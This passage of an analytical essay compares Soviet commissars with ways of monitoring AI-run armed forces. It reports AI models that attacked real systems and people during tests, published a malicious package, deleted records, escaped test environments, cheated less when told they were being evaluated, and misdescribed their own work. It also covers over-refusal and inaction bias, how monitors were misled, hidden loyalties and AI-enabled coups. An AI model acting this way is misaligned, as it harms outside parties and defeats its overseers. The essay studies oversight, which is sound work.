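Small Wars Journal illustrates the effect of delay with missiles fired at a moving ship. If finding and hitting the ship takes 15 minutes, 7 to 33 missiles might give an 80 percent chance of a hit. If it takes two hours, the ship could be almost anywhere in a large area, and the attacker might need more than 100. These figures cover delay from every cause, including slow computers and centralised command, so the committee's share is unknown.

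There are good reasons to doubt that the American plan would work as well as the paper suggests. Jamming a brigade's communications could create the emergency in which its commander is allowed to act alone, and he might then decide faster than before. A political officer can also take over if the commander is killed. Tang (2025), in *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, studied 18 official articles about rules that China issued for political officers in July 2025. Several describe political officers leading front-line training, and some taking up command posts. Tang thinks this makes the army harder to paralyse by killing its commanders, though he accepts that the articles are partly propaganda.

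The paper's evidence is also rather old and official. Much of it comes from Chinese regulations, handbooks and encyclopedias of the 1990s and 2000s, which explain how the committees should work but not how quickly they work in practice. Lim's evidence has a similar problem. One of his examples of a good commissar comes from a 2018 action film that the Chinese navy co-produced. Until China fights a serious war, neither side can show how large the delay is.

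### Russia's new political officers

Russia abolished political officers in 1991 and replaced them with assistants for educational work, mostly chaplains and counsellors. Vladimir Putin began rebuilding the system in 2018, and it has grown quickly since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army’s Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* cites a newspaper interview that Viktor Goremykin, the deputy defence minister in charge of political work, gave four years into the war. He said the number of political staff had "more than tripled", mainly through new posts in units, and that political officers frequently took command in critical situations.

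Neither claim is easy to check. Goremykin gave no totals, and he was speaking on a holiday honouring political officers, when he would be expected to praise them. If political officers took command because the commander was dead or wounded, they were doing what any surviving officer should do. If they took it from commanders who had disobeyed or hesitated, their role was much closer to that of the commissars of 1941. Eurasia Daily Monitor raises both possibilities but has no evidence that settles the question.

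| Army | Political officer's position | Power over the commander's orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, July 1941 | Equal to the commander | Signs every order |
| Soviet Union, after October 1942 | Deputy | None, but reports separately |
| China now | Equal to the commander | Approves plans and usually leads the committee that votes on them |
| Taiwan, 2013 | Specialist | None |
| Russia now | Deputy or assistant | None so far |

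On paper, Russia has brought back the political deputy but not dual command. Its political officers lecture, support discipline and help soldiers stay in touch with their families, much as O'Grady's deputies did in the 1970s.

Eurasia Daily Monitor argues that Putin expanded the system because he doubts his army's loyalty, and warns that it could backfire if resentful officers support a rival who promises to abolish it. That motive is plausible, but an army that has taken heavy losses and constantly needs new men also has ordinary reasons to want officers who keep up morale, and the same officer can do that and monitor loyalty. Russia's choice so far fits the morale motive slightly better, since a ruler who seriously feared his commanders would want someone able to stop their orders.

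Putin could still change his mind quickly, as Stalin did when he brought commissars back in July 1941.

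## Which of these costs would remain if AI systems ran the forces?

No country had an AI-run force in December 2026. Officers and soldiers still made most of the decisions in every army, though AI systems had taken over particular jobs. Any estimate of the costs of monitoring an AI-run force therefore has to draw on those jobs, on tests of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and on what went wrong in the Red Army.

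### What machines already do in war

Automation is easiest to see in Ukraine's drones. According to the blog Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely on short-range attack drones in 2025 and on mid-range ones in 2026. In September, a single unnamed defence source told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet is a US-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. On the Russian side, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that autonomously guided drones struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

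Most systems automate only part of an attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes AI taking over separate functions, such as tracking a target or navigating the last stretch, but typically not the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target. *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication"), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, similarly concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. In November, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described an attack with 28 armed ground robots. But the number of robots is weak evidence of automation, since a person may be steering each one by radio.

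Armies also want AI at headquarters. *China’s Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests that the Chinese army published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and finds that it sought AI in every domain, including systems that help commanders decide. Some of what the army requested may never work. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, warned that AI might be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

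In an AI-run force, the six costs of close monitoring could shrink or grow, depending largely on whether the checker is a person who has to approve each action, as the commissar did, or software that runs alongside the system.

| Cost | If a person must approve each action | If software does the checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Grows | Almost disappears |
| Divided responsibility | Stays | Probably grows |
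| Lost initiative | Stays | Probably shrinks |
| False reporting | Stays wherever people write the reports | Stays wherever people write the reports |
| Loss of competence | Shrinks, but can come all at once | Shrinks, but can come all at once |
| Time and staff | Grows | Shrinks |

These are forecasts, and some are much firmer than others. The one about delay is the firmest, because it is mostly arithmetic.

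### Delay, and approval without a radio link

An AI-run force could make decisions far faster than any Soviet division did. Software that checks them can keep up, but a person can't.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of armed drones makes 600 decisions an hour and that 1 percent of them, or six an hour, are wrong. A supervisor who takes 30 seconds over each decision can check 120 an hour, so checking them all would take five supervisors working without pause. If the drones have to wait for a single supervisor, the queue grows by 480 decisions every hour, and after one hour a new request faces a four-hour wait. If the supervisor checks a random fifth and lets the rest go ahead, he or she will see an average of 1.2 of the six mistakes each hour.

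If jamming leaves the radio links working only 60 percent of the time, drones that need approval would lose about 40 percent of their chances to act, however many supervisors the army hires.

| Arrangement | Right actions carried out per hour | Wrong actions carried out per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 594 | 6 |
| One supervisor checks a random fifth, links always work | 594 | 4.8 |
| Five supervisors approve everything, links always work | 594 | 0 |
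| Approval compulsory, links work 60% of the time | 356 | 0 |
| Approval when the link works, free action when it fails | 594 | 2.4 |
| Software on board catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly blocks 2% of right actions | 582 | 1.2 |

The supervisors here never miss a mistake, which flatters them, since 30 seconds is not long and people get tired.

With links working 60 percent of the time, compulsory approval gives up about 238 right actions an hour to prevent 2.4 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than 99 times as much harm as a right action does good. That could easily be true of a strike that might hit a school, but it almost certainly isn't true of a drone carrying ammunition to a trench. The software does well on both counts, but only because the example assumes that it catches 80 percent of mistakes. An army could not be sure of that figure in advance, and the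 enemy would be looking for the mistakes it misses.

The example also makes human approval look better than it is, because it treats broken links as bad luck. Links fail where the enemy jams them, and he will jam the places he most wants to protect. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian unit jams Russian drones. Depending on their programming, some drones fly on when they lose their signal, and others turn back to the last place where it was good. The unit's commander explained that his men jam a drone of the second kind until it turns back, stop until it comes forward again, and repeat this until it runs out of fuel. They also pose as the operator and send false commands. For a time they could tell a drone to disconnect and reconnect, and it would disconnect, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground.

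If an AI-run force stopped whenever it couldn't get approval, an enemy who blocked approvals could halt it much as its own overseers could. An enemy who could forge approvals would be worse still, a danger the Red Army didn't face because no German could countersign a Soviet commander's orders.

Both armies have responded by building drones that need no link to the pilot at the end of the flight. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. In it, a pilot with the call sign Mex says that a 20 km strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without this ability. NPR describes a test in which a pilot picked out an old car and let go of the control stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The onboard computer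 takes over for about the last 500 metres.

Longer-range drones can fly more of their journey without a link. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's long-range drones can compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, and switch to autonomous control for the final approach. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, judges that this kind of guidance makes drones with a range of 30 to 200 km much harder to jam. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov reports that two jamming domes over Kyiv stop drones guided by GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still get through.

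Ukraine maintains that a person decides on every strike, and the pilot in the test did choose the car. But the person now approves the target beforehand instead of watching until the explosion. Headquarters similarly approved Timoshenko's assaults in Finland days ahead, when requiring a second signature did little harm.

But the earlier someone approves an attack, the less he knows about what it will hit. A pilot 500 metres from a car can see the car. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that if he marks a point two or three kilometres short of a vehicle, the guidance system, which was trained on motorcycles and cars, will adjust towards the vehicle by itself. A person who sends a drone 200 km to search a road for trucks has approved only a road and a kind of target. Requiring his approval delays the army very little, but it gives him little control over what the drone hits.

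How well the guidance works is still uncertain. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needs improvement. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst whom Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed, thinks that "any advantage you get is temporary". If engineers built a radio that nobody could jam, compulsory approval would hinder the forces less, though the supervisor would still need his 30 seconds.

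### Who answers for a decision that nobody had time to read?

Under dual command, two men had a say over an order, and each could blame the other. An AI-run force would have more parties who could blame one another, including the officer who set the task, the supervisor who approved the action, the engineers who trained the system and the company that sold it. A court can punish any of them, but punishing the AI system itself would not deter anyone.

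Writers in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, insist that a human commander must keep final authority over AI, and they argue that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. (Lim is a political scientist in Tokyo, not the Singaporean major who defends commissars.) The number of articles insisting on human authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. Lim stresses that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to commit itself to, and that officers may privately think something else.

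The commitment is hard to keep when decisions come quickly. A supervisor who clears 120 decisions an hour signs off on 960 in an eight-hour shift. He will take the blame for the mistakes among them, many of which he had little chance of spotting. The commissar of 1918 knew little about tactics, but he had at least seen the same reports as the commander.

AI systems could help in one way, by recording what they received and when. The main account of the disaster on the Raate road comes from Chuikov, who had a strong motive to blame Vinogradov, and nobody can now be sure which orders reached Vinogradov in time. A complete log would have settled that question, but not whether the fault lay with Vinogradov for leaving, Chuikov for sending him or Moscow for keeping the division on the road. Divided responsibility would therefore probably remain under automation, and it would get worse if software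 did all the checking, because no person would have signed the orders.

### Caution without fear

A regimental commander in 1938 had seen colleagues disappear, and he became wary of taking risks. But if an army scraps one drone for attacking without orders, the other drones don't become more careful.

Training can also make an AI system this cautious. Developers reward some of its outputs and penalise others, and if they penalise unauthorised attacks heavily and missed opportunities hardly at all, the system will miss opportunities. The Soviet battalion commander whom Blyukher found sitting opposite an exposed enemy faced similar incentives, since a failed attack could ruin him and waiting for an order could not.

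*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models already favour doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do, and traced this bias to fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, asked every question in two ways to separate a preference for inaction from a preference about the result. In one version of a question, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer. In the other, he will do it unless someone stops him. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its only consistent preference is for not stepping in.

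| Model | Parameters | No in both versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 55% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 billion | 17% |

In each family, the model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of size) did better. That matters for armies because a drone has to carry its own computer and may have room only for a small model. The percentages overstate the everyday problem because Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 scenarios on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The eight models they tested gave the double no about 30 percent of the time on these, compared with about 17 percent on a random sample of all the scenarios. These models were well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

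Two studies of how language models answer military questions seem to contradict each other. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that US Army veterans wrote and that a model might treat as unsafe. One model refused 98.2 percent of them, and no model answered more than two thirds. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the US military's rules, and the models rarely refused.

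The difference lies mostly in the questions. The veterans were trying to provoke refusals, and they work with a company that builds military models and gains if ordinary ones look unsuitable. Johns and colleagues asked about rules, a safer subject than weapons. They also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some refusals may only have been badly formatted answers. Even so, the few refusals clustered in questions with serious consequences, such as when a unit may open fire. A system that handles routine matters but refuses important ones would be a bad subordinate.

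Still, this problem is easier to fix than Stalin's. The caution of Soviet commanders built up over years of bad schooling, micromanagement and arrests, and no decree could remove it. An army can retrain a model and install the new version everywhere, but it can't easily correct the model by the right amount. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to think about moral principles before answering made them less likely to answer no to both versions, though some of the improvement came with a shift towards yes in both.

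Too much willingness to act can be as bad as too little. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. A badly trained system could be timid about authorised attacks and bold about unauthorised ones, a combination that no Soviet commissar had to deal with in a commander.

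### Exercises that look like exercises

Someone who knows exactly what the supervisor checks can do just enough to pass. An AI model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes up Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2, its newest model that autumn. Reviewers who looked at the model's internal workings scored 43 percent of its audit transcripts as cases where it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little idea of which way the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, or how far.

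*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task by taking a shortcut. It did so in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when one added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an inspector who announces a test would see about a fifth of the cheating that goes on when he isn't there.

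The July incident points the other way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Here the model's idea that it was in a test went along with less care.

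Armies would face both problems, because they can rehearse a major war only in exercises and simulations. An AI system might follow the rules of engagement in every exercise and break them in battle. Or it might mistake a real war for one of the thousands it had fought in simulation, and treat the people in it as unreal. No one has reported either failure in an army, and both are extrapolations from office and computer tasks. The Red Army had a milder version of the problem, since inspectors could not learn from fair-weather exercises how it would fight in the snow.

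Better inspection may not help. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening.

### What a model learns from frightened officers

Inflated reports could remain a problem because some military AI learns from what people report, and people, unlike machines, inflate reports to avoid arrest. Jaehwan Lim makes this argument about China, where Xi Jinping has been purging the army's leaders.

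On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left Zhang Shengmin as the only one of the six generals Xi appointed to the commission in 2022. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, the political scientist Taylor Fravel describes him as a political commissar who has spent his career on discipline and personnel. The purge extends well below the commission. CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts over 100 generals and lieutenant generals purged or possibly purged since 2022.

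Lim argues that AI gives officers' false reports the authority of a computer. Officers who have watched their superiors vanish tell the leader what he wants to hear, so they report a half-ready unit as ready. The army builds systems to advise commanders from records of readiness, supplies and personnel that include these reports, and the systems repeat the falsehoods. Xi may be turning to AI because he doesn't trust his officers' judgement, but the AI's advice still depends on those officers reporting honestly.

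The damage would vary between systems. A system that recognises ships in radar or camera images learns mainly from sensor data, which officers don't distort to protect their careers. Lim therefore expects the damage in the advisory systems, which are supposed to make up for weak commanders.

Lim cites disciplinary rules that the commission issued at the end of 2025, which warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The leadership evidently believes that units fake both. Lim also cites some 340 articles in the newspaper that link AI to the quality of its data. The newspaper used the phrase for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, after six times in all of 2025. Yet Lim found no article that connects the purges, the false reports and the AI.

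That silence is weak evidence, as Lim partly concedes. Officers who had noticed such a connection could not have published it in the commission's own newspaper. The rise in talk of fabrication might also come from a campaign against it, in which case the data may be improving. No one outside the Chinese army has shown that a particular system learned from a particular false report.

Xi's purges might instead improve the army's records if they removed enough corrupt officers, who have to falsify records to hide what they steal. According to an analysis in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, the purges aimed mainly at improving readiness in an army where corruption may have compromised equipment, personnel and training. Whether the records get better or worse overall depends on whether the remaining officers are more afraid of being caught lying or of reporting bad news,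 and outsiders can't tell. The Chinese army would be short of good data in any case, since, as The Decoder notes, it has little combat experience to learn from.

Inaccurate records could make an AI model misleading even if the model itself had no flaw. In the Red Army's wartime personnel records, commanders usually listed captured men as missing. A model trained on those records would predict that Soviet soldiers seldom surrendered, and a general who used it to plan for an encirclement would be badly misled.

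An army with no human reporters would escape most false reporting, but not necessarily all of it. When peralice read the runs in which Fable 5.2 had cheated, some of Fable's descriptions of its own solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code. The differences mattered, and fear did not cause them. An army would have to check its machines' reports about themselves against some other record, just as the Soviet government should have checked its commanders' figures.

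### Withdrawing a model and shooting a general

When Stalin's government shot a general, it lost what he knew. An army that withdraws an AI system can keep a copy. It can restore the system if the suspicion proves wrong, and if the suspicion proves right, engineers can keep testing the copy to find out what went wrong. The police of 1937 learned nothing from the confessions they forced, even though they had the men alive to question.

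Suppose, again with invented figures, that a purge reduces an army's skill in command by 40 percent for five years. That loss equals two years without any command. Withdrawing the AI system that runs the whole force might leave it with no command for three days, while technicians load an older version that is 10 percent worse and serves for six months. That loss equals about three weeks without command, so on these figures the loss from the purge is over thirty times as large.

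But three weeks spread over six months is very different from three days with nobody in charge. Stalin's generals had different faults, and when the police arrested one, his neighbour could still command. Every copy of a model has the same fault, so an army that finds it must either keep fighting with a system it distrusts or stop everywhere at once. The enemy may find the fault first. Running two or three different systems side by side would reduce this risk, but it would take more engineers and cause more conflicts between systems that don't work well together.

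The fallback also depends on officers who can command. After machines have commanded an army for ten years, few of its officers will have done so themselves. If they had to take over, they would be in the position of the regimental commanders who had to run divisions in 1938.

Partly automated armies could lose human competence faster than the Red Army did, because a ruler who believes software can fill the gap has less reason to spare an able general he distrusts. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders may hope AI will make up for an officer corps they consider weak. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the Chinese army's main leadership posts have a permanent holder. Lim reads the long vacancies as a sign that Xi finds them tolerable, but they might equally be a pause before a reshuffle. Joel Wuthnow, whom Lim also cites, thinks the disruption is temporary and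 worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have less standing to contradict Xi.

A ruler might also pass over the most capable AI system for a weaker one that he understands better. The models of dictators and their deputies predict the same choice with people, where he avoids the ablest because he can't be sure of them. He would lose some fighting power, but the choice might still be right, since Fable 5.2 was more capable than Fable 5.1 and a simple test was more likely to give misleading results about Fable 5.2.

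### What the watching would cost in people

Replacing commissars with software would free many educated people. CSIS credits AI with replacing 99 percent of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, and reading the logs of an AI-run force is similar work. The software would need computers, engineers and people to check that it still works, but it would take far fewer people than assigning a commissar to every commander.

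Compulsory human approval has the opposite effect. If 600 decisions an hour require five supervisors, round-the-clock cover in eight-hour shifts requires fifteen, without allowing for illness or leave. An army with 330 such groups of drones would need about 5,000 supervisors, as many people as Saddam Hussein's Military Security Service employed to watch the whole Iraqi army. If the drones made decisions ten times faster, it would need 50,000. Commissars never had this problem, because the commanders they checked wrote orders at about the speed a commissar could read them.

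Some of the cost is unrelated to speed and would remain. A ruler who isn't sure he can trust his AI-run army has the same reason Saddam had to keep a separate force near the capital, and the people or machines in that force won't be available at the front.

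## Who would watch an AI-run force, and could it be done without dividing command?

Checks on an AI-run force have to guard against systems that depart from their orders and against people who use perfectly obedient systems to seize power. The Red Army's commissars faced both dangers in the same person, since a general who planned a coup would also be disobeying orders. In an AI-run force, the two could come from different places, and a check against one can make the other worse.

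### When systems depart from their orders

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other people's computers. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. In each test, a model was given an invented story and had to find a secret hidden on a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it did.

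- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it looked for money to pay for a phone number, and in the end found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, and the model used these to get into a security company's database.
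- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the invented one, and it copied user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake. When engineers reran it from the same point, it usually went on attacking.
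- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

These are separate from the July attack in the British government's test, where the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI has had similar trouble. Several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment the same month, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

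Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the task, so none of this was mutiny. The models were more like an officer who shells the wrong village because he has convinced himself it is the one on his map.

Anthropic then had to judge, as Trotsky's commissars did, whether its subordinates had acted in good faith. In July it reported that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation and regretted having relied only on the models' stated beliefs. Engineers had rerun Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and only unmistakable proof made it stop. No commissar could rerun Vinogradov's retreat from the Raate road with one fact changed, so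 inspectors of an AI-run force would have a better test of good faith than the Red Army did. But the test takes weeks, so the results would come only after a battle was over.

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack something, but an army would be giving it such orders. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5, though Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to the real world.

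### When systems obey the wrong person

Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* examines how a small group could take power using future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. It describes three ways in which such AI would make a coup easier. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

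Much of the danger of an AI-run force is that a plot would need fewer people. If a plot needs 30 officers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing or informing, the chance that nobody does is about 4 percent (0.9^30). If machines replace most of the officers and the plot needs only three people, that chance rises to about 73 percent.

The 4 percent figure is too low, because officers are more likely to go along when they see their colleagues doing so. Human soldiers do not reliably prevent coups, as Syria's run of them up to 1970 showed. Still, a plotter with an obedient AI-run force would have fewer people to persuade than any Syrian colonel did.

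Measures meant to keep AI systems from departing from their orders also make a coup easier. If the systems are trained to obey more strictly and headquarters can stop or redirect all of them, whoever controls headquarters has an army in which no system refuses an order. Training systems to refuse certain orders makes a coup harder, but a commander in the middle of a battle can't easily tell such a refusal from a fault.

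A plotter who removed the people who might refuse his orders would also lose the people who could tell him whether the machines were still doing what he wanted.

### Five arrangements

Two hypothetical cases help compare ways of monitoring an AI-run force. In one, drones sent to destroy an ammunition convoy find a civilian convoy with similar trucks and attack it. In the other, a general orders the same drones to surround parliament.

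| Arrangement | Soviet counterpart | Cost in battle | The wrong convoy | The general and parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each action | Dual command | High when the fighting is fast or the enemy jams the radio | A supervisor may stop the attack if he can tell the convoys apart | Supervisors may refuse |
| Reporting afterwards | The commissar's written objection to a higher council | Almost none | The report comes after the attack | The report comes too late, perhaps to the general himself |
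| Monitor under the commander | Political deputy | Small | The monitor may stop the attack | The general switches it off |
| Monitor answering to another authority | Special sections | Small if it only reports | The monitor may stop the attack if it has the power | The monitor warns someone, unless its own chief is in the plot |
| Limits built in before delivery | None close | No delay, but no flexibility either | No effect unless a limit happens to cover it | The drones refuse, if a limit covers it and the general can't remove it |

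**Approval before each action** reduces fighting effectiveness the most, especially where the enemy can jam the request. It can also miss harm that builds up gradually. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours each, and a supervisor asked to approve "register an email account" might well have said yes. But it does offer protection against the general, because an army that needs 5,000 people to approve its drones' actions has 5,000 people who can refuse. That works only if they don't all owe their jobs to him. A commissar's signature protected the party because the party, not the commander, had appointed him.

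Trotsky's rule was that a commissar who thought an order mistaken but honest should report it afterwards. Records of what each AI system did would make such reports far more complete, but somebody has to read the records. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three of the incidents. The fourth, an attack in January, was in a set of transcripts the company had overlooked, and it was found in August. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts, automatically picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had its own model, Claude, review those. The wider search found no other case as serious.

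Sampling would not have worked, because the first three incidents came from only six runs. If each run was one transcript, an inspector who read a random 1,000 of the 141,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of them. So software has to do most of the reading, and software from the same developer may have the same blind spots as the systems it monitors. Reports could still help against the general if his preparations took time. Someone outside his command who was reading the records would see a change in who may give the drones orders weeks before the drones reached parliament.

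**A monitor under the commander** is well suited to preventing a strike on the wrong convoy, because the commander also wants to avoid one. Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. The filter in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. Another monitor, which reads records afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that judges actions and ignores explanations would be harder to mislead this way.

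A commander tired of false alarms can make such a monitor less sensitive, and he will be tempted to in a hard battle. The monitor is useless against a disloyal commander unless it can also report to someone else, as the Soviet deputy commander for political affairs could after 1942.

**A monitor answering to another authority** fills that gap. Machines would not fear it as soldiers feared the special sections, so only the human commanders still in the force would lose any initiative. The weak point is whoever the monitor answers to. SMERSH answered to Stalin, so it protected him from his generals but did not protect anyone from him. In Iraq in 1973, the security chief himself plotted a coup.

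Democracies could have the monitor report to a legislature or a court. Civilian AI has a much weaker arrangement of this kind. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. Preparing for this outside review has already helped, because the company found the overlooked transcripts while collecting material for METR. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas the special sections never needed a division's consent. An inspector whom the army could send away would be of little use in a coup.

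The commander still commands alone if the outside monitor can only read and report. If the monitor can also stop an action, it has a commissar's veto, and a plotter who took control of it could stop the loyal part of the army from acting.

**Limits built in before delivery** have no close Soviet counterpart. The nearest is Order No. 227, which banned unauthorised retreat, but a frightened commander could still break it. A system trained never to take a certain action needs no radio link to enforce the limit and causes no delay. It also can't make sensible exceptions, so if its makers have ruled out firing near hospitals, an enemy will put guns beside one for protection.

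Training does not guarantee that such limits will hold. Anthropic's own models attacked strangers despite their training. Anyone who can train a limit into a system can also train in a secret loyalty by the same means, so the buyer has to trust the maker or be able to check.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought publicly over limits of roughly this kind. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

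US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

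On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In early March he formally labelled it a supply chain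 risk. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that he did so separately under two laws, which is why two courts have ruled.

The Pentagon's best argument is about responsibility, since voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but can't remove a supplier. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump policy institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. The worry had some basis. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk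 label on Anthropic*, the appeals court noted that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an operation then under way abroad.

The evidence that Anthropic wanted a say over individual operations is thin. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, based the charge mainly on a December 2025 meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also cited an unnamed Anthropic executive's question to another supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei confirmed before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

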